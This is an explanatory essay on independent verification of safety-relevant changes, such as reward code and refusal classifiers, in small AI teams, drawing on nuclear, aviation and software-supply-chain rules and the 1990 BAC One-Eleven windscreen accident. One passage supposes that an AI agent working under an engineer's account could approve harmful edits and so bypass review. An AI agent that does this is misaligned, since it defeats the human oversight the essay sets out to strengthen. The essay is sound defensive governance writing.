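# Independent verification of safety-relevant changes in small AI development teams

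## Who checks a change, and why independence matters

In independent verification, a competent person who did not do the work checks it once it is finished. Nuclear plants, airlines and software companies rely on it because people tend to overlook their own mistakes. AI developers face the same problem with the code, data and settings that shape a model's behaviour, and many work in teams too small to have a second expert.

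Suppose a three-person team trains a language model, and one engineer edits the reward code, which scores the model's answers during training and so determines which behaviour the training strengthens. The edit changes how many points an answer loses when it helps someone do harm. The engineer has reread the edit and found nothing wrong, but the training run starts tonight, one colleague is on leave and the other is on a long flight. The engineer could approve the edit alone, delay the run, ask an AI model to look over the code, or start the run and have a colleague check the edit on Monday, before anyone outside the team uses the model. To choose well, the engineer needs to know what a second person adds that a careful author cannot.

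### Which changes count

A safety-relevant change is a change to code, data, prompts, settings or access rights that could make an AI system or its safeguards cause or permit harm. Its author is the person who made it or directed the AI tool that made it. An engineer who asks a coding assistant for a patch and then reads the patch is still its author, so that reading does not count as a check by a second person.

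| What changes | What it does | How a small error could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | Scores the model's answers during training | A reversed sign rewards answers the team meant to penalise |
| Training-data filter | Drops unwanted documents before training | A pattern that matches too little lets dangerous instructions through |
| System prompt | Supplies standing instructions ahead of every conversation | A new sentence contradicts an older safety instruction |
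| Refusal classifier | Screens requests and blocks dangerous ones | Swapped labels block harmless requests and pass dangerous ones |
| Evaluation sandbox | Seals a model under test off from real systems | One open network rule lets the model reach outside machines |
| Monitoring threshold | Sets how suspicious an activity must look before staff get an alert | A misplaced decimal point silences the alert |
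| Access rights | Determine which people and AI agents may read or alter what | An agent keeps permission to delete files after its task ends |

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) tells operators of nuclear facilities to decide what belongs on such a list by starting from a safety analysis of what would happen if someone set a component wrongly. Radiation monitors, valves that hold back toxic material and emergency systems qualify. So do ordinary components whose handling could trigger or disrupt a safety system. An AI team could easily miss this last category, which might include a logging library that is not itself a safeguard but that the monitor depends on. The Department has since archived the guide, but its definitions remain usable.

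The guide also exempts a component from independent verification if the system would work even with that component in the wrong position, or if an operator would know of the error immediately. An indicator light on a valve is not enough to justify the second exemption. Reward code fits neither exemption well. If a sign is reversed, training rewards the wrong behavior, but the score still rises as expected, so the engineer's chart looks normal.

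### Verification, testing, approval and audit

Verification means checking that a finished change meets its specification and has no harmful side effects. In independent verification, a competent person who did not make the change checks it. In self-verification, the person who made the change checks it as a separate step after finishing the work, as the engineer did by rereading the edit.

In the U.S. Department of Energy's definition, a verifier checks work against established criteria and does not change it. Both requirements matter in software. Without a written statement of what an edit should do, a colleague can only judge whether the code looks reasonable. And a colleague who repairs a line becomes its author. *Source*, the source-code part of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for protecting software against tampering, addresses the second problem by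 tying the reviewers' agreement to the final revision, so additions made during the review also need review. One of SLSA's example controls cancels all earlier approvals when someone modifies the proposal.

Testing runs the software and compares the results with expectations, and it can serve as verification. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepts a suitable testing programme as one way to check a nuclear design, alongside design reviews and alternative calculations, but it still wants people other than the original designers to do the checking. Otherwise, a test can repeat the designer's mistake. In the reward code, if the engineer believes that a larger number means a larger penalty but the program treats it the other way round, a test by the same engineer will probably be based on the same belief and pass.

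Approving a change means deciding to let it into the codebase. Google reviews essentially every code change first, and its process separates three permissions. Another engineer confirms that the code is comprehensible and does what the author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone certified in the programming language approves the style. One reviewer often grants all three, and a senior author may already hold the last two, but the first must come from another engineer. Under these rules, a technical lead with full authority over the reward code still could not verify their own edit to it.

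Verification also differs from validation, which means checking whether the software serves its purpose. A colleague can verify that the new penalty matches the specification exactly even though the specification describes a bad goal. NASA's *SWE-223*, a handbook entry on when projects may reduce independent checks, assigns both verification and validation to the same outside analysts. An outside audit differs even more from verification. Auditors from another organisation typically sample a team's records over months and judge whether the team followed its own rules, and they seldom check an individual change before the next training run.

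### What the second person is for

A second person checking a change has two jobs, and the first is to catch honest mistakes. The U.S. Department of Energy reasons that even a proficient operator can err, but two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Google says reviewers can read a change without the bias of the author's perspective, which even the best engineers cannot do for their own changes. It also reports that authors take a little more care with a change when they have to send it to somebody.

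The second job is to prevent one person from acting alone. Two-party review requires two people to agree to a change before it takes effect, and software often enforces this rule. SLSA places it at the highest of four levels of source-code protection and recommends it to organisations that want strong guarantees against unilateral changes. Under SLSA, both people must be trusted persons, meaning humans whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers of a change that someone else uploaded.

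Self-verification can do only the first job. An engineer who wants a harmful edit to go through will approve it at the recheck, and so will a thief with the engineer's password. An AI agent working under the engineer's account may do the same. The danger is real, since xAI attributed some of its Grok chatbot's posts in May 2025 to an unauthorised edit of the system prompt.

In practice, a review may do only one of the two jobs. A colleague who clicks "approve" without understanding the code catches no mistakes, but a saboteur still has to get past a second person. A colleague who reads the code closely a week after release may find the mistake but has prevented nothing. Prevention also depends on who can switch the review rule off, and in a team of three that may well be the author of the change. SLSA partly addresses this by requiring an organisation to restart its claim of continuous enforcement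 from a new revision if enforcement of a control lapses. An administrator can still switch the rule off, but doing so breaks the record of continuous enforcement.

### Three parts of independence

To be fully independent, a check must be done by someone other than the change's author, who uses different information or a different method and is not subject to the author's deadline or authority. Small teams often assign a different person and assume that the other conditions are met.

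The person who checks a change must also be competent. The U.S. Department of Energy describes the verifier as a separate qualified person and requires specific training on the systems that person verifies, so a colleague who designs the user interface may not be qualified to verify reward code. The checker can still be a colleague. The federal rule on the design of spent-fuel storage, in the text published by FindLaw, lets checkers come from the same organisation as the designers.

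It is harder to ensure that the verifier relies on different information from the operator. A U.S. Department of Energy guide describes a verifier who watches an operator read the procedure, check the label, operate the component and tick off the step. The verifier will naturally assume that all went well, although the operator may have misread the procedure or the label. The remedy is to separate the two by time and distance, so that the verifier comes later, alone, and goes through the procedure from the start. A later check is too late when an error takes effect at once, as when a wrongly placed electrical jumper would shut down critical equipment. In such cases, the two people identify the component independently and agree on the action, and then one watches the other perform it. The guide calls this concurrent dual verification.

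When an author talks a colleague through an edit line by line, the colleague is in the same position as the watching verifier. The colleague would do better to read the specification first, work out by hand what scores a few sample answers should receive, and only then run the code. This amounts to alternative calculation, one of the methods the NRC lists.

Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a conference preprint on a method for estimating human error in nuclear plants, trace linked failures to a shared mindset. If people misunderstand a situation, their later actions will go wrong in the same direction until new information corrects the misunderstanding. A different crew or a long interval may help but is no guarantee, because an organisation's culture can preserve the same belief. A misunderstanding makes a second failure more likely because the wrong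 line looks right, whereas a slip, such as a mistyped minus sign by an engineer who knows what the line should do, does not. This suggests that engineers rechecking their own changes will catch typing errors more reliably than misconceptions.

Whaley and Kelly also say that a second checker adds little when the checker looks over the operator's shoulder, the two know and trust each other, and the check uses no form. Code review in many start-ups largely fits this description.

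Small teams find it most awkward to free the verifier from the author's deadline and authority. NASA's independent analysts take no part in development, report to a separate organisation and draw on a separate budget, so the project cannot shrink the check to save money. A company of three cannot copy this, but it can let the verifier refuse a change without penalty and set the time for the check before deadline pressure begins. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, judge time pressure by the margin between the time a task needs and the time people have, and they associate extreme stress with threats to a person's self-esteem or professional status. A new employee who has an hour to pass or block the founder's edit may face both pressures. The guidance concerns plant operators, so it gives a reason to expect worse reviews under such conditions but does not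 show how much worse.

### The arithmetic of a second check

The value of a second check depends on a quantity that teams rarely measure, the conditional miss rate. This is the share of the errors missed by the first check that the second check also misses. With it, the number of faults that survive is:

faults left = faults made × share missed by the author's recheck × conditional miss rate of the second check

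Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team makes 100 safety-relevant changes in a year and that 10 contain a fault. The people who made the changes recheck their own work and miss 5 of the 10. If a second person's conditional miss rate, the share of those 5 that they also miss, is 40%, 2 faults remain. If it is 80%, 4 remain. In both cases the team can truthfully report that two people looked at every change.

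Nuclear risk analysts have formulas for how dependence raises this rate. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) restates those of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a method set out in a 1983 handbook. When the first of two tasks has failed, the probability that the second also fails is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *k* is the second task's probability of failure when nothing links it to the first, and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The table applies the handbook's five levels of *a* to the invented example, with *k* at 40% and five faults left after the author's recheck.

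| Dependence | *a* | Conditional miss rate | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 40% | 2.0 |
| Low | 1/20 | 43% | 2.2 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 49% | 2.4 |
| High | 1/2 | 70% | 3.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5.0 |

The 80% case corresponds to an *a* of two thirds, which falls between the high and complete levels. The levels themselves are not measurements. Yang and Park point out that the handbook assigned them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them once data became available, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Their preliminary estimates, from student operators on a reactor simulator, range from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions, with 12 to 16 trials per pair. These data concern consecutive steps in operating a plant, which is quite different from one person reviewing another's code. The formula is much more useful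 for showing how dependence works than for predicting how many faults a given team will miss.

The rate can also rise without shared beliefs, because the author's recheck tends to remove the easy faults and leave the second person a harder set. A reviewer who catches 60% of all faults in a trial may catch well under 60% of those that an author has already missed, even if the two have never spoken. The arithmetic covers only honest mistakes, because the author's recheck won't remove a fault the author introduced on purpose.

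### Four answers for a team with nobody to spare

A team that cannot get a second person in time has a few substitutes. One is deferred verification, where the team releases the change provisionally under stated limits and has it independently verified afterward, like the Monday check in the opening example. Another is a compensating control, a different safeguard that the responsible people accept when the required one is not available. NASA lets small projects propose internal reviews, automated testing or additional oversight as compensating controls, but the project has to justify the reduction in writing, and a senior safety official outside it makes the final decision. A team can also use an AI reviewer, a language model asked to find faults in a change.

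People who have thought about the problem disagree on which of these substitutes, if any, will do, and their answers fall into four views:

- The author must never be the verifier, so a change waits until a second competent person has checked it.
- Self-verification is acceptable as a recorded exception, as in European and UK aviation, where an engineer working alone may in some circumstances carry out a reinspection of their own critical maintenance task.
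- The independence of the check should rise with the possible harm, so that a minor change may need only the author's recheck while a dangerous one needs an outsider.
- Tools and AI reviewers can replace the second person, provided that they find enough of the faults that the author misses.

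## The view that the author must never be the verifier

On the strictest view, the engineer who edited the reward code cannot approve the change, and the training run has to wait until someone else does. Neither the engineer's experience nor a deadline justifies an exception, because people who hold this view do not trust authors to judge when their own work can go unchecked.

US airlines must have critical maintenance inspected by someone other than the person who did it. British rules in 1990 required a second inspection for far fewer tasks, and that June an airliner took off with a windscreen that one man had fitted with the wrong bolts and signed off alone.

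### The British Airways windscreen

On 10 June 1990 a British Airways BAC One-Eleven jet left Birmingham for Malaga with 81 passengers and six crew. As it climbed through 17,300 feet, the left windscreen blew out and the escaping air pulled the captain halfway through the opening. Cabin crew held on to him until the co-pilot landed at Southampton 22 minutes later. The captain had broken bones and frostbite, but everyone survived. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch traced the cause in its *Report on the accident to BAC One-Eleven, G-BJRT over Didcot, Oxfordshire* (1992).

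A shift maintenance manager had replaced the windscreen 27 hours before the flight, and the aircraft had not flown in between. Two of his engineers were absent that night and the morning shift was also short-staffed, so he did the job himself between about three and five in the morning and then certified his own work.

Ninety bolts hold this windscreen in place from the outside, so cabin pressure pushes against the bolts instead of pressing the glass into its frame. Of the bolts he fitted, 84 were about 0.026 inches (0.66 mm) too narrow, and the other six had the right diameter but were 0.1 inches (2.5 mm) too short. The narrow bolts went into the nuts because the threads of both had the same pitch. In later tests, the narrow bolts slipped at an average torque of 4.7 pound-force inches, while the maintenance manual called for 15.

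The mistake began with the old windscreen. Nearly all its bolts were slightly too short, although they had held for four years. The manager took one to the store and correctly matched it to part number A211-7D. The stores supervisor told him that the windscreen took A211-8Ds, but did not insist. Only four or five 7Ds were left in the drawer, so the manager drove to an unstaffed store, where he compared bolts by sight and touch in poor light and picked A211-8Cs. He did not look at the drawer labels, although he now knew the part number he wanted.

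He then had several chances to notice that the bolts were too narrow. Their heads sat too deep in their holes, visibly unlike those in the neighbouring window. But he was stretching across the aircraft's nose, and his left hand, which held the screwdriver bit in place, hid the bolt he was tightening. The threads also slipped, but this felt much like the click of the torque screwdriver reaching its limit.

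The following night the manager changed another windscreen, this time with 8D bolts supplied for the job. He remembered using 7Ds the night before and decided that the two aircraft must have been built to different standards. A behavioural psychologist engaged by the AAIB thought it likely that he had also seen the gaps around the bolt heads and blamed oversized holes. The psychologist wrote that people who are content with their understanding of a situation often need overwhelming evidence before they revise it. The manager already had innocent explanations for two of the warning signs, so he would probably have reached the same conclusion if he had checked his own work again.

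No rule required a second person to check the work. British regulations called for duplicate inspections of control systems and, from September 1985, of "vital points", where a single assembly error could cause a catastrophe. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, interpreted a vital point as a single point, usually in a control system, so a part held by many fasteners did not count. A waiver also made it optional to define vital points on large aircraft of older types, including the One-Eleven. For most other work, CAA-approved procedures let one authorised engineer do the job and sign for it. Nobody reviewed the shift manager's own work, although he reviewed his engineers' work.

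The AAIB concluded that an independent final inspection would very probably have found the error. It recommended that the CAA review self-certification of safety-critical tasks when the aircraft returns to service without a functional check. This falls short of the strict view, because the AAIB sought a review rather than a ban and left out work that is tested before the flight. The manager also made no separate, formal recheck, so the accident is better evidence against a lack of verification than against self-verification done properly. Even a strict rule would have helped only if the windscreen had been on its list of covered tasks.

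### Why supporters allow no exceptions

The aircraft was not due to fly the next day, but a team was coming in on overtime at half past six to wash it. The manager knew that a wash team had turned up the previous week and not been used, and although nobody had pressured him, he wanted the windscreen finished in time. Opponents of exceptions can reasonably ask how an exception for urgent work would stay confined to real emergencies if an experienced engineer will hurry a safety-critical job so that an aircraft can be washed on schedule. In a small AI company, a reserved block of computing time or a promised demonstration could easily have the same effect.

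The manager's methods were not unusual for the workplace. When the psychologist described them to the other shift supervisors, all but one found them reasonable. The manager had tightened the bolts to 20 pound-force inches instead of the specified 15 because, in his experience, they worked loose. The AAIB judged that he had probably been departing from procedures for a long time. It cited industrial studies in which 400 to 600 near misses occurred for every serious accident, so a shortcut can appear to work for years.

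The psychologist also suspected that maintenance staff treat a lack of inspection as a sign that managers care more about saving money than about safety. He considered the opposite worry, that people become careless when they expect an inspector to catch their errors, but thought people who take pride in their work would be more careful. These are one expert's judgements about one maintenance base, but they make it plausible that informal shortcuts spread. The manager's shortcuts were informal, though, and authorised exceptions with a record and a supervisor may have different effects.

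If authors may approve their own changes in an emergency, anyone who wants to slip in a harmful change can do so by falsely declaring an emergency. Requiring a form, a signature and a waiting period will not help much, because a dishonest author can fill in the form, sign it and wait.

However, supporters can overstate what the second person adds. The psychologist calculated that if each of two people has a 1% chance of missing a fault, the chance that both miss it is 0.01%. That is correct only if their misses are independent. With "high" dependence under the formula in the previous section, the second person would miss about half of what the first missed, so the chance that both miss a fault would be about 0.5%, or about fifty times the psychologist's figure.

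### The American airline rule

In US regulations, a *required inspection* is a check on maintenance that an operator has listed because a mistake in it could endanger the aircraft. Paragraph (c) of the airline rule, *§ 121.371 Required inspection personnel* (eCFR), bars anyone from doing a required inspection of their own work. The section has no exception for senior staff or urgent repairs.

The rest of the section requires inspectors to have the right certificate, training and authorisation from the airline, and to be under the supervision and control of an inspection unit while they inspect. A mechanic's foreman therefore cannot simply tell the nearest colleague to sign. The airline must keep a current list of its inspectors and the inspections each may perform, and tell each of them in writing what their responsibilities and limits are. It may arrange for another organisation to do the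 inspections, as long as that organisation keeps such a list.

The same ban applies beyond the airlines. The eCFR's *§ 125.251 Required inspection personnel* covers large aeroplanes flown outside airline service, and *§ 91.1429 CAMP*, as reproduced by Angle of Attack, covers aircraft in shared-ownership programmes that follow a continuous maintenance programme. For these programmes, the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) also requires the operator's manual to contain instructions that prevent people from inspecting their own work, so the operator has to plan for a second person in advance.

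### Helicopters at remote sites

A helicopter may break down at a remote site where the only mechanic is the one who repairs it. Paragraph (d) of the eCFR's *§ 135.429 Required inspection personnel*, which governs commuter and charter operators, provides for this. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, may approve procedures that let a pilot perform a required inspection when no other qualified person is available. Five conditions apply:

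1. The operator must employ the pilot. A mechanic cannot ask a passing pilot from another company to sign.
2. The operator must satisfy the FAA that each pilot it authorises has the training and qualifications to inspect. Being able to fly the helicopter is not enough.
3. The inspection must follow a mechanical interruption, such as a breakdown, and must not belong to the operator's planned maintenance programme. Otherwise an operator could put off routine work until the helicopter was far from base and then plead that nobody else was there.
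4. Someone must inspect the item again after every flight until a certificated mechanic, other than the one who did the work, has inspected it.
5. If the repair involves a required inspection item in the flight controls, the operator must test the helicopter in flight and have the item reinspected before approving it for return to service.

Paragraph (c) of the same section still bars the person who did the work from inspecting it. The exception allows an inspector with less mechanical expertise, but that inspector must still be a second person. "Reinspected" in the fifth condition therefore means inspected by a second person, whereas in European and UK aviation the engineer who did the work may reinspect it. The American text has not changed since 1986.

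For the three-person AI team, the nearest equivalent of the pilot is a colleague who could not have written the reward code but has learned beforehand how to check it, perhaps by calculating the scores of sample answers by hand. The third condition would still rule out the edit in the opening example, because adjusting a penalty before a training run is planned work. Fixing a classifier that fails while the public is using it would come much closer to meeting that condition.

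The fourth condition defers verification but sets an unusually strict limit, since each flight triggers another inspection. An AI team might copy it by pausing training at fixed intervals to examine the model's behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because a mechanic can replace a bad part after a flight, but correcting faulty reward code doesn't undo what a model has learned from hours of training on it. The team would also need to keep an earlier copy of the model to return to.

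### Equivalent rules for software and AI

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, has a similar rule for the code of companies that handle payment cards. Version 4.0.1 neither added nor removed requirements, according to the Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*. It was still the current version in June 2026, according to *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, a guide by the security vendor Bright Defense.

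WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, an unofficial copy of the requirement, covers companies that review their own software by hand before release. Someone other than the author must do the review, and that person must know both secure coding and how to review code. Management must then approve the result. A person formally responsible for releases can count as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A company that relies on this provision needs three people for each change, which would be the whole team in the opening example.

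However, the requirement applies only if the company reviews code manually. The accompanying guidance allows automated review, manual review or a mixture, so the rule about authors does not apply to a company that uses only automated review. PCI DSS therefore supports the strict view about human reviewers without requiring one for every change. It also lets a company use a knowledgeable outside reviewer.

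Two-party review under SLSA, the software supply-chain specification, is stricter about involving a second person, since it covers every change to a protected branch, a line of code that a team has chosen to guard. Reviewers approve a change only for a particular destination, so code moved from an experimental branch to the one that trains the team's public model generally needs another review, although routine automatic merges are allowed. This matters for AI work because a setting that is harmless in an experiment may be dangerous in a live system.

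The specification allows an exception to two-party review for "trusted robots", such as Dependabot, a program that updates the outside software a project relies on. An organisation may give such a robot standing permission to merge changes without two reviewers, provided that no one person can influence its identity or code alone. An AI coding agent that acts on one engineer's instructions would probably fail this condition. If the agent submits changes under its own account, two people would have to approve them, because only a human can count as a trusted person.

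A team can choose not to adopt the rule. SLSA recommends only its second level to organisations of any size, and that level requires a reliable record of who changed what. A developer working alone can meet the second level and, with the right technical controls, the third. An honest developer would claim no higher level, because using a second account of their own does not provide a second person to review the change.

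AI laboratories have published some two-person rules. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This mainly protects against theft and would not on its own stop an engineer from approving their own reward code. The same month, after the Grok prompt changes, xAI came closer to a review rule by promising that employees would no longer be able to alter the prompt without review.

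### What a team of one can do

Suppose a developer who runs a public chatbot alone discovers at two in the morning that the latest release swapped the labels in its refusal classifier, so the chatbot is answering dangerous requests and refusing harmless ones. The fix is one line long, but the strict rule forbids the developer from releasing it without a reviewer, and the chatbot keeps giving dangerous answers while they look for one. A team of three might lack a reviewer a few times a year, during holidays and illness, but a solo developer lacks one for every safety-relevant change.

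Defenders of the rule would tell the developer to take the chatbot offline. The developer then only has to be right that something is wrong, not about how to repair it. Redeploying the previous version may also work if someone else has already reviewed it. Under SLSA's fourth level, reverting a change in the protected branch needs two people, like any other change, but redeploying an earlier approved version doesn't change the branch. A team that plans to rely on either method should have a second person check the off switch and the restore procedure before it needs them.

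Withdrawal has limits. Switching off a faulty safeguard while leaving the model running makes matters worse, so the developer may have to shut down the whole service, including parts that people depend on. Withdrawal also has no effect on model weights that others have already downloaded. But a repair would not reach those copies either, so waiting for a reviewer does less harm in that case than it first appears.

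When the work is planned, the team can usually wait. The One-Eleven could have stayed in its hangar, since nobody needed it the next day. Another licensed aircraft engineer was also on shift that night, repairing a water leak in a galley. If the rules had required a second inspection, the manager could have asked him to look at the bolts or left them for the morning shift. Similarly, delaying the run until someone has checked the reward-code edit costs the team money and perhaps means losing its place in a queue for computers, but it harms nobody outside the team.

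A lone developer can also borrow a reviewer, as both the US airline rule and PCI DSS permit. Code7700's *Case Study British Airways 5390* advises pilots whose aircraft depend on a one-mechanic shop to volunteer to check the mechanic's work. A volunteer can help by spotting an unevenly seated bolt, but would need training and authorisation to qualify as an inspector under the FAA's rules.

A competent outside reviewer has to learn the system, agree to keep it confidential and get access before an emergency happens. Under SLSA, an outsider may read and comment on a change, but their approval does not count until the organisation has made them a trusted person. Some developers will not find a suitable reviewer or will be unable to pay one. Supporters of the strict view have to accept that these developers should not run a system in which their mistakes could cause serious harm, and that this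 would keep some capable people out of the field.

The rule is hardest to defend when the developer cannot safely wait for a reviewer or shut the system down. Suppose an AI agent is managing a clinic's emergency appointments and a fault starts deleting them. Stopping the agent would leave patients without a booking system, letting it run would delete more appointments, and the reserve reviewer does not answer the phone. A defender of the strict view could blame the clinic for having no manual backup, and would often be right, but the developer would still have to decide what to do that night.

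## The view that self-verification is acceptable as a recorded exception

Aviation rules in Europe and the UK would let an aircraft engineer in the position of the clinic's developer repair the fault and then check the repair alone. This exception applies only when the engineer had arranged for a second person who unexpectedly became unavailable, as happened to the developer when the reserve reviewer didn't answer the phone. The engineer then does a *reinspection*, a separate, recorded check of the finished work that replaces the second person's check.

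The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, included reinspection in a 2012 proposal. It intended it for line stations, where engineers service aircraft between flights and sometimes only one mechanic is available. EASA's *Comment Response Document 2012-04* (2013) contains the industry's objections and the agency's replies. The UK left the EASA system at the end of 2020 and now amends its rules separately, so the wording described below is the UK's.

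### What an independent inspection involves

A *critical maintenance task* is work on an aircraft, engine or propeller in which an error could directly endanger the flight, such as adjusting the flight controls. Whoever does the maintenance decides which tasks qualify and must follow each one with an error-capturing method, usually an independent inspection.

The CAA's *AMC4 145.A.48(c)(2) Performance of maintenance* advises approved maintenance companies to comply by dividing the work between two people. The "authorised person" does or supervises the task and takes full responsibility for its completion. The "independent qualified person" inspects the result and attests that the task is complete and that the inspection found no deficiencies. The authorised person may release the aircraft to service or sign off the task only after this attestation. The company's work card should identify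 both people and give details of the inspection.

One company told EASA that its inspectors usually also released the work they inspected, and asked whether one person could hold both roles. The agency replied that two different people must hold them and that nobody who performs or supervises the work can be its independent inspector, so a supervisor counts as an author for this purpose.

The rule demands less independence in other respects. When a flying club asked what the inspector had to be independent from, EASA said only the task. A colleague with the same shift, manager and deadline would qualify. However, the inspector decides what the inspection covers. The CAA had wanted the author to decide this, and EASA refused.

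A company must be able to show that its inspectors have training and experience in the specific inspection. EASA's draft went further and required an inspector to hold at least the same subcategory of engineer's licence as the author. Operators with thinly staffed stations objected. Air Greenland suggested accepting flight crew or ground staff trained for the particular task, and EASA replaced the requirement with several routes to qualification. The CAA now gives three examples:

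- staff whom the company has authorised to release or sign off that task
- staff authorised to sign off a similar task on a similar product, who have also had practical training in the task they will inspect
- an aircraft commander with a limited authorisation to certify maintenance, practical training, and enough experience of both the task and independent inspection

Widening the pool in this way makes a second person easier to find, so fewer companies should need an exception.

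An inspection should establish that parts are correctly assembled and locked and that controls work in the right direction. On a control system, the inspector looks at every part that someone disconnected or disturbed, moves the system through its full range, and checks cable tension and clearance. The inspector also watches the whole system operate, tests how it interacts with any connected systems, and confirms that new software is the right version for the aircraft. The inspection extends well beyond the part the engineer touched because a reversed control can look correct at each connection, just as reward code with a reversed sign can look correct line by line.

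Some errors can't be found by inspecting the finished work. GE Aviation, an aircraft engine maker, pointed out that the torque on certain nuts can't be checked after tightening without disturbing them. EASA replied that companies could devise other error-capturing methods for such tasks.

### When engineers may inspect their own work

Reinspection follows the same conditions as an independent inspection, except that the engineer who did the work also inspects it. A glance over the finished job would not count, because the engineer has to check the same points and record the reinspection on the work card before releasing the aircraft.

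The CAA limits reinspection to unforeseen circumstances in which only one person is available to do the task and inspect it. It does not count a shortage as unforeseen if the organisation had not assigned a suitable independent inspector to that line station or shift. Assigning one may not be enough, since a company that rosters an inspector it knows will be on holiday has foreseen the shortage. The table applies this reasoning to small AI teams.

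| Situation | Had the team assigned a suitable reviewer? | Would the shortage be unforeseen? |
|---|---|---|
| A solo developer has no arrangement with any reviewer | No | No |
| In the opening example, one colleague is on leave and the other is on a long flight | No, and both absences were planned | No |
| The same team assigns a colleague to the check, who falls ill that afternoon | Yes | Yes, if no other reviewer is available |
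| A solo developer pays an outside engineer to be on call, but cannot reach them | Yes | Yes, if this is unusual |
| The assigned reviewer has missed the last five Friday checks | Only on paper | No |

The exception is mainly useful to teams that normally have a second reviewer, and a team that never has one can never use it. Aviation practice therefore offers little support for a solo developer who wants to approve every change alone and log each approval.

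The CAA's test makes a company responsible for shortages that it created or could have planned for. This may seem harsh on small teams, but if any shortage justified reinspection, a company could avoid independent inspections by employing fewer people.

The condition that only one person is available is also harder to meet in software development than in aircraft maintenance. A commenter from the NHAF Technical committee wanted inspectors to be physically present, to stop companies sending photographs or webcam images to an inspector elsewhere. EASA declined because it did not think it could exclude remote inspection. A colleague in another country can read a code change as easily as one in the next room, so a team could meet the condition only if it could not reach a competent reviewer anywhere in time.

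### Smaller organisations and licensed pilots

The rules above apply to companies approved under Part-145 of the maintenance regulations. A parallel set, Part-M, covers the usually smaller organisations approved under its Subpart F and engineers who work outside any such organisation. The CAA's *AMC2 M.A.402(h) Performance of maintenance* contains the same exception for reinspection with a slightly different test, under which a shortage does not count as unforeseen if nobody suitable had been assigned to the particular task. The CAA's *AMC2 CAO.A.060(h) Maintenance standards*, which covers a further class of organisation, also applies the test to each task.

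A company could meet the Part-145 wording by showing a rota with a suitable inspector on each shift, whereas the Part-M wording requires it to name someone for each critical task. The Part-M wording makes more sense for an engineer who works from job to job without shifts. It is also harder to satisfy with a rota that nobody has checked against the work to be done.

Part-M is more flexible about who can inspect. In a Subpart F organisation, suitable training and relevant experience of the task can be enough without an engineer's licence. Outside such an organisation, the inspector must hold either an engineer's licence in any category or a valid pilot's licence for the aircraft type, and should also have training and experience in the task. The American exception for helicopters at remote sites also relies on trained pilots, but it applies only after a breakdown. The CAA does not require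 a breakdown, so an independent engineer can arrange for a pilot to inspect planned work.

The engineer who did the work must judge whether the inspector is competent. A commenter from Pegasus Airlines argued that this compromised the inspector's independence and that the organisation should make the judgement. EASA replied that the provision applied to work done outside an organisation. In that case there may be nobody else to judge, but the engineer could still choose an inspector who is unlikely to find fault.

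The CAA also limits the author's influence by not accepting an inspection in which the author, after finishing the work, shows the inspector how to inspect it. An engineer who had misunderstood which way a control surface should move would teach the pilot inspecting the work to look for the wrong movement, and the pilot would see that movement and take it as correct.

The restriction applies only to explanations given after the work. An engineer may train a pilot beforehand. This could also pass on a misunderstanding, but the pilot would have time to read the manual and ask someone else. An engineer who works alone therefore has to find and prepare an inspector before starting the job. Part-145 has no equivalent wording, but the companies it covers must have procedures to show that their inspectors already have the necessary training and experience.

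### The same task on more than one system

Aircraft carry duplicate systems so that one failure does not bring them down. If the same engineer makes the same mistake on both systems, the duplicate offers no protection. The CAA's *AMC 145.A.48(c) Performance of maintenance*, which applied until July 2024, told companies how to divide the work to avoid this. During a single maintenance check, no one should have to remove, install, assemble or take apart the same type of component on several systems of an aircraft if a failure could affect safety. For example, one engineer might replace a pump on the left engine and another the same pump on the right.

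This arrangement limits the damage from a misunderstanding even if every inspection misses it. An AI team has a similar reason not to let one engineer write both a refusal classifier and the monitor that should detect the classifier's failures.

The two sets of rules again differ on exceptions. Under Part-145, one person could do the identical tasks and reinspect them only in unforeseen circumstances. For engineers under Part-M, the CAA's *AMC M.A.402(g) Performance of maintenance* calls for planning to use different people, but allows reinspection whenever only one person is available, without requiring the shortage to be unforeseen. An engineer who always works alone could apparently rely on reinspection regularly for identical tasks that are not critical, but the stricter test would still apply to critical tasks.

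EASA's 2012 draft had a similar gap in Part-145. Spain's aviation authority noticed that the word "reinspection" covered both an emergency substitute for an independent inspection and a routine precaution, for instance when one person attends an aircraft between flights. It warned that readers would confuse the two, and EASA reworded the text. An AI team that borrows the term could make the same mistake. A careful second reading is good practice for every change, but it replaces an independent check only under the stricter conditions.

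### Objections from both sides

Thirty-seven aviation authorities, professional bodies and companies sent EASA a total of 193 comments on its proposal. Some thought the exception for reinspection was too narrow, and others thought it was too generous.

Air Greenland has stations hundreds of miles apart, typically with one licensed mechanic each. It asked to use reinspection for planned work too, after an assessment of how complex and critical each task was. The French civil aviation authority warned that requiring two people for some tasks would put one-person maintenance organisations out of business. The Swiss Aircraft Maintenance Association said that small operators at remote stations had worked safely for years, and that only accident statistics, not individual cases, could justify a stricter rule.

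EASA responded to the French and Swiss comments by adding reinspection to Part-M. This was a smaller concession than it appears, because the UK version limits reinspection to "unforeseen" circumstances. A one-person workshop can use it when its inspector falls ill, but still has to find an inspector for planned critical work, although that inspector need not be another licensed engineer.

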